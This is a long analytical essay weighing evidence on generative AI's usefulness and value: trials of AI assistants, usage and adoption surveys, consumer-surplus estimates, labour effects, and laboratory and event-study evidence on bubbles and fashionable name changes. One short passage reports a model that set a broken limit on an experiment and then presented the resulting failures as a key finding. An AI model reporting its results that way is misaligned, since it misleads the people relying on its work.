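If someone in California does not respond to a debt lawsuit, the court can rule against them by default, but it must check the paperwork first. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case file, which averages 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 judgments the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a ruling altogether.

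In a randomised trial, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without an AI assistant. The assistant checked each legal requirement and quoted the passages it relied on, so that students could verify its advice. Students who had it were on average 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate per requirement, and either difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p < 0.0001). The gains were largest on requirements that called for a long search through the files, where students made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time.

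The students had more time than court staff, so Worledge and colleagues consider the test conservative. But the same team designed the assistant and ran the trial. The answer key also came from law students, who settled disagreements by majority vote, so the accuracy figure partly measures agreement with other students.

How the software presents its results seems to matter a great deal. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries of the complaints improved neither speed nor quality. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes larger gains in a 2025 experiment on tasks such as drafting letters and complaints. Law students used either a model that could look up outside sources or one that reasoned in steps, and their productivity rose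 by between about 30% and more than 100%, depending on the task. Lawyers with decades of practice might gain less than students, since in customer support the least experienced workers gained most.

A more basic problem in office trials is that many people ignore the tool. Microsoft 365 Copilot adds AI to email, documents and meetings. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), firms gave licences to a random half of the participants for at least six months, but on average only 38% of licence holders used Copilot in a given week. If it saved each of those users an hour that week, the average saving per licence would be 23 minutes. Most firms had also left their highest-priority workers out of the trial because half the participants would not get Copilot. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) tracks the time workers spent in Microsoft's programs but not the content they produced,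 so less time on a document could mean that the worker was more efficient or that the document was worse.

### Can a model do the job alone?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's work without help. Staff marked each model's output against a checklist of what they would expect from an employee. The test was not a randomised trial, because it did not compare workers with and without AI.

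None of the six models in the November 2026 round met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). An October round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the checklist (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

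A score of 65% does not mean the model saves 65% of the work. In one experiment that Hong and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person would have to know the subject well to catch this mistake, and would then have to rerun the experiment.

The test also leaves out some of AI's successes. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A tool that gets a failing score can still be useful, since a flawed first draft can save its user an hour.

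### From minutes to money

Suppose an office worker writes three documents a day, each taking 30 minutes without AI. A 40% time saving, as in Noy and Zhang's trial, would be 12 minutes per document. The trial's times already included any checking participants chose to do, but a real document may need more, say five extra minutes. The worker's time costs $40 an hour, the month has 20 working days, and the AI subscription costs $20.

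| | Per document | Per month (60 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing time saved | 12 minutes | 12 hours |
| Extra checking | 5 minutes | 5 hours |
| Net time saved | 7 minutes | 7 hours |
| Value at $40 an hour | $4.67 | $280 |
| Subscription | | $20 |
| Net saving | | $260 |

Checking time matters much more than the subscription price, which half an hour of saved time covers. If checking adds 11.5 minutes per document, the worker only breaks even, and if it adds more, using AI is a net loss. Some of the engineers in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reported that prompting and reviewing could take longer than the time AI saved.

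The $260 also depends on what the worker does with the seven hours. A salaried employee who spends them waiting for the next assignment has an easier month, but the employer gains nothing. A freelancer can use them to take on more clients, though clients will get most of the benefit once rivals with the same tool cut their prices.

### What the trials miss

The choice of tasks can bias a trial in either direction. In an early experiment, programmers with GitHub Copilot wrote a very basic web server 56% faster than those without it, but Becker and colleagues point out that the model's training data probably contained many similar programs. A fixed task can also understate the benefit of AI, because it leaves out work that people would never have attempted without it. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 31% of the engineers who answered named speed on their usual tasks as the main value of coding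 agents, 30% named work in unfamiliar code or subjects, and 24% named being able to explore or try more things.

Most trials are also too short to show whether quality lasts. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment that took each participant about 20 minutes. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes Alibaba's far larger trial of a customer-service agent, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats but lasted only 17 days. Alibaba then gave the agent to everyone, which left no comparison group for measuring later effects.

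Some evidence suggests that quality does suffer later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who programmed using agents with people who used chatbots. Agents helped with the initial task, but their users understood the resulting code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. These users were no better at extending the code afterwards, yet they preferred agents. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites Faros AI data on 22,000 programmers. Their individual gains persisted, but review time and bugs per programmer grew several times faster. That comparison was not randomised, and other changes at the programmers' companies may have contributed.

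The largest gap is between doing a task faster and producing something that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active programmers a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread. Programmers who adopted autocomplete and both kinds of agent in the study saved 180% more batches of code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more finished versions of software.

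The steps that still depend on people could explain most of this drop. If programmers spend half their week writing code and half reviewing it, they can at most double their output, even if the writing becomes instant. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI-written code is a poor substitute for the human effort needed at later stages, so additional code mostly waits for review.

They also found that new apps had become more common in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people need time to find the good ones. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit.

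People choose when to adopt AI, and some may do so just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, and by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. Their estimate of a gain of about 40% from autocomplete alone is also consistent with the randomised trials of Cui and colleagues. It is less certain that the method works as well for agents, for which they had no comparable trial.

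### Running the same test on a token

A similar trial of bitcoin as money would be harder to design. Giving one villager a wallet reveals very little if no shop or relative will accept bitcoin. Researchers would have to give wallets to whole villages chosen at random and compare them with villages that got none, which takes many more people. El Salvador offered its Chivo wallet to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group.

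Changes in bitcoin's price would also make the results of such an experiment harder to interpret. Someone who receives $30 in bitcoin gains or loses money as the price moves, and may keep using the wallet because the price is rising rather than because they find it useful.

Stablecoins would be easier to test. Researchers could offer free stablecoin transfers to a random half of a group of migrants, then compare how much money reached each family after all fees. But the trial would work only where people already exchange stablecoins for local cash, and the result would depend on how many people did so.

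## How widely generative AI is used and what users would pay: surveys and usage logs

In randomised trials, researchers give people an AI tool. Outside trials, people decide whether to use one, and employers decide whether to pay for it. Those decisions are another test of stand-alone usefulness, since people who keep using AI presumably find it helpful, unless a manager requires them to use it.

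### How many people use it

The largest totals come from companies that count their own users. OpenAI described its 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 as "collective", which suggests that the total covers all its products. Google's Gemini app had 950 million monthly users on 22 July 2026 and more than a billion by 11 August, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026). Google still gave the figure as one billion in late October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

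Weekly user counts are stricter than monthly ones, because someone who opens an app on one day a month is counted in every monthly total but in only about one weekly total in four. Adding the totals for ChatGPT and Gemini would count many people twice. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81% of the American AI users surveyed used ChatGPT and 55% used Gemini, so at least 36% used both.

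National surveys avoid the double counting. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) survey about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online every quarter. They define generative AI, give ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and ask whether people use it for their job and outside their job. In May 2026, 45% of workers used it for their job, 55% of all respondents used it outside their job, and 62% used it for either, up from 45% in August 2024.

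These questions don't specify a time period, so an occasional user can answer yes. Bick and colleagues still consider their figures a lower bound, because people may not realise that the writing suggestions in their email program come from generative AI.

Regular use is less common. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026, half used AI at work at least occasionally, 28% used it a few times a week or more, and 13% used it daily, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Even so, more Americans probably use AI at work every day than paid for anything with cryptocurrency in a whole year (2% of adults).

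Edison Research's survey seems less believable than Bick and colleagues'. Edison found that 65% of American adults in May 2026 had used an AI platform in the past week, up from 52% in February, according to PPC Land (2026). Bick and colleagues found a smaller share using AI at all, and their figure rose by only about 6 percentage points between November and May. Edison may have counted more products as AI, but a rise of 13 points in three months looks too fast.

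The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 51% of American adults did not use chatbots, and 60% of those non-users cited lack of interest rather than lack of access or skill. Not using a chatbot is stronger evidence of lack of interest than not using bitcoin, because people can try a chatbot without waiting for others to join.

### How many firms use it

Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Between 17% and 20% had done so in the surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October the share was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

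Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, instead counts the customers who paid an AI supplier during the month. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the result as more than half of "all businesses", but the index covers only firms that use Ramp, which are probably keener than most on new software. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares the Census and Ramp figures with a McKinsey survey in which more than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

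| Source | Share using AI | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | A respondent says the organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | An executive says the firm uses AI |
| Ramp, September 2026 | 55.9% | The firm paid for an AI product that month |
| Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | 24.6% | The firm says it used AI in the previous two weeks |

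Firm size accounts for part of the gap. If one company with 91 employees used AI and nine one-person firms did not, only 10% of firms would use AI, but 91% of workers would have an employer that did. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on Census data from the winter of 2025–26, found a smaller difference: the 18% of firms using AI employed 32% of workers.

The person who answers a survey for a firm may also not know whether its staff use AI. An employee who pastes a customer's letter into a free chatbot counts as a user in a survey of workers, but may not count in a survey of firms and doesn't count in Ramp's payment data. Conversely, a firm that buys a hundred subscriptions counts as a user in Ramp's data even if nobody logs in.

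The Census Bureau has changed the wording of its question about AI use, so drawing a single trend line is risky. Until November 2025 it asked firms only whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, it has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The share of firms with at least 250 employees that reported using AI rose from around 30% to 40.7% within 2026, before that last change, so new wording does not explain that growth.

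### What people use it for

Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government database, and asked them to tick the tasks they do, then the ones for which they regularly use AI. The highest rates were 61%, for both reading documents to gather technical information and preparing research reports, while nobody reported using AI to drive trucks or collect biological specimens from patients.

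Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". More than 40% of tasks have adoption rates above 20%, but none has a rate above 70%. Some of the rates come from small samples, and the ranking allows samples of as few as 20 people. If a tenth of workers used AI for a task, a sample of 20 would contain no users about 12% of the time.

AI's capabilities only partly predict who uses it. Only 17% of medical secretaries use AI, although one common measure predicts 61%, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The likely reasons are privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, perhaps because people discover new uses as they learn, or because those who had the most use for it started first.

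Outside work, people most often use chatbots to search for information, which about four in ten American adults do, according to Pew Research Center (2026). No more than a quarter use them for fun, for images or for medical advice, and one in ten use them for emotional support.

AI companies can observe what people type instead of relying on what users remember. In OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), more than three quarters of consumer messages asked for information, practical guidance or help with writing. This agrees well with the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which 83% of users sought information, 55% wanted practical guidance and 54% used AI to write.

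The logs are less reliable for identifying specific job tasks. The software that sorts the conversations has the text but usually not the user's occupation, so it may file a lawyer's request to tighten a contract clause under editing documents instead of legal drafting. OpenAI's researchers put more than 15% of chats in the editing category, although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that lists editing as a task. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, the chatbot behind the Anthropic Economic Index. No two of the four sources agreed closely, with every correlation below 0.4.

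A company that studies its own customers also learns nothing about people who tried the product and left, and heavy users supply most of the conversations. Outsiders cannot check the classification without access to private chats, and the company has a commercial interest in which findings it publishes. Logs do not show whether an answer was good, since someone may repeat a question out of interest or because the earlier replies were useless.

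### What it would take to give it up

Most people pay nothing for AI, so sales are a poor guide to its value. Economists can instead ask how much money someone would need to go without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American AI users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a payment. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

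An example with five users shows how yes-or-no answers can reveal an average. Suppose these are the smallest payments that would persuade each of them:

| User | Smallest acceptable payment |
|---|---|
| Ana | $2 |
| Ben | $4 |
| Chloe | $12 |
| Dev | $102 |
| Ella | $500 |

Ana and Ben would give up AI for $10, so 60% of users would keep it at that price. At $50, 40% would keep it, and at $200 only Ella would. If researchers plot the share who keep AI against the size of the offer, the area under the line equals the average payment users would require, which is $124 here. The median is only $12. If Ella had wanted $1,000, the average would have risen to $224, but the median would have stayed the same.

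These payments are already net of the price. If Dev pays $20 for a subscription and would demand $102 to give it up, he values the tool at $122, because he would also save the $20. His consumer surplus is the $102.

The real figures for March 2026 were close to these, with an average of $124.50 and a median of $11.48. Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied the average by 115 million users and 12 months to get an annual consumer surplus of $172 billion in the United States. Their July 2025 survey gave an average of $98 and a total of $116 billion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* now puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026. The average value per user fell slightly after March, so the increase came from additional users.

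Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson of $97 billion for 2024, based on the same $98 average and 82 million users. But a small survey by the same team in December 2024 found a median of 52 cents. If the average was also lower then, the benefit in 2024 may have been well below $97 billion.

The totals depend heavily on a few people. In the March survey, 12% of those offered $500 refused it. That is roughly 33 people, since there were seven offers and only about 270 people would have received the $500 one. The calculation treats them as if they would have accepted exactly $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. If they would all have refused $1,000 too, raising the cap to that amount would add about $83 billion to the annual total.

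Nobody in the survey had to give up AI, and people may ask for more money when the question is hypothetical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the bias should be similar in each survey, which would make the estimated growth more reliable than the estimated level. The sample may also over-represent enthusiasts. About a quarter of respondents had a paid subscription, compared with roughly one in eighteen of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide. That gap is large, even considering that Americans are richer than the average user and may have access through work.

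People also usually demand more money to give up a tool than they would pay to get it. Someone who would not spend $20 a month on a chatbot might still turn down $20 to give up the free version. Half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for less than $12, which suggests that AI is a convenience for the typical user. A minority, presumably including many who use it for work, value it far more.

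A more awkward problem is that the survey asks people to give up AI while everyone else keeps it, so their answers may not measure stand-alone utility. A student might demand $200 because classmates with chatbots would get better marks, even if the student would be just as happy in a world without chatbots. In a 2023 study of social media, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that many students wanted payment to leave TikTok on their own, but would have paid for everybody at their university to leave it together. Asking AI users about giving up AI both alone and together would show how much of the $124.50 reflects the fear of falling behind rather than usefulness.

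The estimate also leaves out losses that AI use causes other people. A translator who loses half her clients to AI may still ask for $30 to give up the chatbot she uses for recipes, and only the $30 enters the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also exclude digital addiction, the loss of skills, and possible benefits such as faster scientific discovery. The $172 billion therefore measures users' gains, and society's net gain could be higher or lower.

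Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their estimate with $14.2 billion, a forecast of worldwide consumer spending on generative AI in 2025. The comparison fits the earlier evidence on value capture, but it is only a rough guide because the two figures cover different years and places, and the forecast excludes sales to businesses. They also found that people valued AI about equally whichever chatbot they used. If users see the products as interchangeable, losing one would matter little to them, and no single company can charge anything like $124.50.

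### Effects on pay, jobs and productivity

Time saved by AI might raise workers' pay or output. In the second quarter of 2026, American workers reported that AI assisted 6.3% of working hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of working hours, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. If all the savings came from the 39% who had used AI for work in the past week, they saved an average of a little over two hours per 40-hour week. Workers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

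For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations, including teaching, accounting and programming. Users reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than about 2%.

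This is strong evidence that early chatbots did not change what people earned. It is weaker evidence about their usefulness, because a salaried teacher who plans lessons faster may gain a free evening with no change in pay or official hours.

In the survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but only for 1.5 hours a week on average.

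The Census Bureau's figures appear to show even less change in employment. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their number of employees in the previous six months, while 2.3% said it had raised the number and 2.0% said it had lowered it. But most of those firms did not use AI. If every firm that reported a change was among the roughly 18% that used AI, then about a quarter of users saw some effect on jobs. Nearly as many firms reported decreases as increases, but the numbers of jobs added and cut may differ more.

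About one in four organisations that piloted an AI system for a specific business task put one into full use with a measurable benefit, based on figures in *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and about 300 public AI projects. It found that 60% of organisations had looked into such systems, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had reached full use with a measurable benefit. The report is also the source of the most quoted evidence of failure, that 95% of companies' AI pilots produce no return, but the 95% includes organisations that never ran a pilot.

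General chatbots did better in the same report, with about 40% of organisations having deployed them. Employees at many other companies were using personal accounts without telling anyone. The popular version of the claim is wrong, but even the corrected figure of one in four is uncertain because the sample was small and not random.

Firms have reason to question their AI bills. If a company pays $30 a month for each licence and only 38% of licence holders use the tool in a given week, as in the Microsoft Copilot trial, it pays about $79 a month for each weekly user. In the McKinsey survey that Benaich cites, nearly 90% of respondents said their organisation used AI, but only 37% credited it with some increase in operating profit. Attributing profit to AI is guesswork, because managers do not know what their firms would have earned without it.

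### Three replies

One reply is that firms need time to adjust. In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve", in which a firm that adopts a new technology first spends money and staff time on training and reorganisation. This can lower its measured productivity before the gains arrive. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* notes that flat national productivity figures are consistent with this account, but equally consistent with AI bringing only modest gains even after it has spread.

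People can use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing result unless they say when they expect the recovery. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey do give a timeframe, expecting AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. Firms have predicted their own adoption well. In early 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June matched that figure, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Productivity is harder to predict, and even if the executives are right, 1.4% over three years is a small effect.

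Supporters of AI also argue that it has real benefits that go unrecorded. This is convincing for home use, since a free answer to a question about a rash adds nothing to national output. At work, a manager could overlook a saving of 2.2% of hours. In a firm of 50 people, that is about one extra employee's time spread across everyone's week, and workers spend some of it on longer breaks. Even if they turned all of it into extra output, the gain since ChatGPT's launch would average roughly 0.6% a year, which ordinary swings in productivity could easily hide.

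The third reply is that much of the evidence is old. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish surveys ended in 2024, before most workers had access to agents, and executives who look back three years from early 2026 are averaging over a period when many firms barely used AI. This is a good reason not to treat the Danish results as a forecast, but it does not explain why average weekly hours among people who use AI for work stayed flat between late 2024 and May 2026, while the models improved greatly. Better models may have let people do more in the same time, or most users may have already found the few tasks they wanted help with.

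## Whether usefulness moves investors: laboratory markets and event studies

Bitcoin's price and its number of users rose together, but that does not show whether usefulness affects what investors will pay. Experimenters can set an asset's value in a laboratory and watch people trade it, and researchers can measure how prices in real markets move just after news about a company or a technology.

### Trading an asset with a known value

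In a laboratory asset market, volunteers use real money to trade shares in an asset the experimenter has made up. The best-known design comes from *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988). Each trader starts with some cash and some shares. A session usually has 15 periods, and at the end of each one every share pays a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability. The average dividend is 24 cents, so a share is worth 15 × $0.24 = $3.60 at the start, and its value falls by 24 cents each period to zero. The experimenter tells everyone the current value before each period.

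The prices in this example are invented, but they follow the typical path for first-time traders that Porter and Smith describe in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*.

| Period | Dividends left | Value of a share | Most the dividends could pay | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | $3.60 | $9.00 | $2.50 |
| 5 | 11 | $2.64 | $6.60 | $4.00 |
| 8 | 8 | $1.92 | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| 12 | 4 | $0.96 | $2.40 | $2.80 |
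| 15 | 1 | $0.24 | $0.60 | $0.30 |

Someone who buys at $4.80 in period 8 and keeps the share will lose $2.88 on average. To break even, they would need the 60-cent dividend eight times in a row, a chance of 1 in 65,536. By period 12, even the highest possible dividends would not cover the price. The only sensible reason to buy is to resell before the end.

Smith and colleagues saw a bubble and then a crash in 14 of their 22 sessions. Porter and Smith report that in the standard version of the experiment, prices among new traders reach two to three times the share's value, and each share changes hands five or six times. Smith and colleagues also paid traders to forecast the next period's average price. The average forecast followed recent prices and missed the turning points. Similarly, people signed up for crypto apps after the price of bitcoin had already risen.

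This result counts against the claim that a useful technology keeps its assets near fundamental value. These traders knew the value to the cent, which no investor in an AI company does. Fixing the dividend at 24 cents, which removed any uncertainty about payouts, did not make the bubbles significantly smaller. *Bubbles, Crashes and Endogenous Uncertainty in Linked Asset and Product Markets* also reports bubbles in a more realistic experiment, where the dividends were the profits of a firm that sold goods in a second laboratory market.

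However, some of the buyers may have been confused. In 2001, Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott ran sessions in which buyers could not resell their shares, which ruled out speculation. Prices still went above the shares' value, so those who paid these prices were making mistakes.

### Taking away the dividend

A better test of whether usefulness matters is to vary what buyers can get from an asset besides its resale price. Shinichi Hirota and Shyam Sunder did this in 2007. In some sessions, traders could hold a share until it paid its dividend. In others, they had to leave before the dividend was paid, and what they received depended on forecasts of the price the next traders would pay.

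Prices settled near the dividend's value when traders could wait for it, but could drift to almost any level when they could not, because each trader was guessing at other traders' guesses and the dividend was too far off to constrain those guesses. This supports the claim that speculation sets the price of assets with little use of their own. It also fits the model of Biais and colleagues, in which a coin can be worth whatever people expect it to be worth.

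The experiment is an incomplete model of bitcoin because its shares had no use as money. It also bears on AI shares, since a trader who plans to sell them in a week is in the same position as Hirota and Sunder's short-term traders, however useful the company's product is. The important factor seems to be whether enough investors are willing to hold the asset for its income.

Sophie Moinas and Sébastien Pouget went further in their 2013 "Bubble Game", where everybody knew that the asset was worth nothing. Three people get the chance to buy it in turn, and the price rises tenfold each time. Each buyer risks €1 of their own, and an outside backer covers the rest. Buyers get €10 if they resell the asset and nothing if they can't. For someone indifferent to risk, buying is worthwhile if the chance of reselling is above 10%.

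In one version the only possible prices are 1, 10 and 100. Anyone offered the asset at 100 must be last and should refuse. Anyone offered it at 10 can work this out and should also refuse, and so should anyone offered it at 1. Many people bought anyway, and they were more willing to buy when the price was further below the maximum. Either they had not fully worked through the reasoning, or they expected that the next person wouldn't. In another version the price had no upper limit, so nobody could be certain of being last, and buying could be a reasonable gamble.

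Crypto trading is closer to the version of the game without a limit, since nobody knows who the last buyer of a coin will be. But people who hold bitcoin as digital gold don't think it is worthless, so the game applies more to the trade in joke tokens than to them.

### Learning, and who the traders are

Laboratory bubbles mostly disappear when the same people trade together again. In the sessions that Porter and Smith reviewed, shares changed hands 5.8 times among first-time traders, 3.0 times among second-time traders and 1.6 times among third-time traders. Prices were close to the share's value by the third session, though only three sessions of the standard design included third-time traders.

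Clearer instructions also help. Traders seem to be confused by experimental shares that lose value on a fixed schedule, because most real shares do not. When Michael Kirchler, Jürgen Huber and Thomas Stöckl (2012) told traders they were buying shares in a gold mine that was running out, prices stayed much closer to value.

Both results suggest that simple errors cause much of the overpricing in these markets, but experienced investors are not necessarily immune outside the laboratory. Reshmaan Hussam, David Porter and Vernon Smith (2008) found that bubbles could return among experienced traders after the experimenters changed the dividends and the amount of cash. A new technology is a change of this kind. Each crypto boom also brought in millions of people who had not been through the last one. The eToro customers who lived through the crash of early 2018 kept trading coins as before.

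Porter and Smith also report that allowing short selling did not significantly shrink bubbles. This is weak evidence against theories that blame overpricing on pessimists' inability to bet on a fall, because those theories are about investors who disagree over an asset's income, and here everyone knew what it was. There were also only four such sessions with new traders. Ernan Haruvy and Charles Noussair later found that short selling lowers prices, sometimes below the share's value. Borrowed money had a clearer effect, making bubbles among new traders larger.

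Most of the volunteers were students. Porter and Smith found no significant difference when the traders were small-business owners, corporate managers or professional share dealers taking part for the first time. A group of business people from Tucson, Arizona, produced one of the most severe bubbles. In a larger comparison, Utz Weitzel and colleagues (2020) found that professionals' markets could also produce bubbles, but less readily than students' markets.

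Students may be reasonable stand-ins for the young amateurs who made up much of the crypto market, but poorer ones for the pension funds that own AI shares. Laboratory sessions last a few hours and involve small sums. A fund manager has far longer to think, but may also lose clients if the fund misses a boom, a pressure that laboratory participants don't face.

### Measuring the reaction to news

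Event studies use real investors and real money. The idea is to work out how an asset would have moved anyway and subtract that from how it did move:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the asset normally follows its market, and α is its usual drift. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period. Suppose a share has no drift and normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market rises 2% on the day of an announcement, the share should rise 3%. If the share actually rises 10%, its abnormal return is 7%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

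The method measures only the part of the news that surprised investors, and it cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together. It also doesn't show whether investors were right. If the price later falls back, they probably overreacted, but the later the fall comes, the more likely it is that something else caused it.

*Pricing the Unprovable* (2026) applies the same formula to Zcash, a coin designed for private payments, using bitcoin to represent the market. In the day after notice of a flaw in Zcash's software, the coin beat its expected return by 18.5 percentage points. Statements about the repair made little difference. Then it emerged that nobody could rule out earlier exploitation of the flaw, and over the next day Zcash's return was 16.2 percentage points lower than expected.

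Zcash had already lagged by 13.4 points in the day before that last announcement, so the announcement may not explain the whole fall. Still, investors seem to have cared whether the coin was sound, so a price can react to news about the technology even without a firm anchor.

### Adding a fashionable word

If a company changes its name and nothing else, its future profits should stay about the same, so a large rise in its share price would suggest that investors are paying for the new name.

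The classic evidence comes from the internet boom of the late 1990s. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that added ".com" to their names. The companies' shares rose by an average of 74% over about ten days, a figure that Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching* also cites. The gain was similar whether or not a company did much of its business online. Shares also rose when companies dropped ".com" after the crash, which is hard to explain by a change in how useful the internet was to them.

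The crypto equivalent was Long Island Iced Tea, a small drinks maker that renamed itself Long Blockchain in December 2017. Intelligize says the company's shares rose more than 400% in a day, before it had found a blockchain partner, while Fortune puts the rise at 500%. Nasdaq was already threatening to delist the company, and did so within months.

In *Riding the Blockchain Mania*, Cheng, De Franco and colleagues studied a broader group of 82 American companies that had mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency in an official filing by June 2018. Shares in companies with only vague plans jumped in the week around the filing and lost most of the gain within 30 days. The jump was larger when bitcoin was rising. Shares in companies with a blockchain product, a customer or another serious commitment barely moved, according to the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Riding the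 Mania of Blockchain* (2019).

Cheng and colleagues point out that investors probably already knew about the real projects, so the filings describing them contained little news. The result therefore doesn't show that investors preferred talk to substance. They also found that over time the shares of companies with real activity followed bitcoin more closely than those of companies with vague plans. Investors could evidently tell the two groups apart to some extent, even if some overpaid for the vague plans at first.

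Other studies also find an initial jump, but differ on whether it lasts. CXO Advisory summarises a study of 207 American shares, which rose 15% when the companies announced blockchain investments and then gave back 10%. In *How Much Is Blockchain Related News Worth?* (2023), Ji and Jiang found an average two-day gain of 81% in the United States, and all their American companies were still above their starting price a year later. That wasn't true of every company that tried this, as Long Blockchain shows. In mainland China and Hong Kong, they found an initial gain of only 9%, which many companies later lost. *Market reaction to blockchain news* (2026) covers 593 Chinese announcements and finds larger gains at companies whose business did involve blockchain, the opposite of the American pattern.

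Many of the buyers may not have believed the announcements. Fortune's *Companies' Stocks Are Skyrocketing When They Pivot to Blockchain* (2018) reported that experienced day traders were buying these shares to profit from the surge and did not much care whether the technology was real. Their trading resembled the Bubble Game, except that the shares were usually worth something.

### The same trick with AI

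Name effects have also appeared in AI, so they don't require a technology with little stand-alone use. In April 2026 the shoe company Allbirds announced that it was selling its shoe business for $39 million, raising $50 million and becoming an AI computing company called NewBird AI. Fortune noted that it had no AI products and no experience of running data centres. Its shares rose from just over $2 to more than $24, then fell back below $10 by the end of the month, according to *A rose AI by any other name* (Brown, 2026).

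The shares were still worth several times their old price, and the company had changed far more than its name. A price of $24 may also reflect very few trades. Axios reported that small investors had put in relatively little, and it quoted the investment bank William Blair, which blamed a shortage of tradable shares, automated buying and hype. *With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight*, an Axios article from the same week, describes a social media company that promptly renamed itself Myseum.AI.

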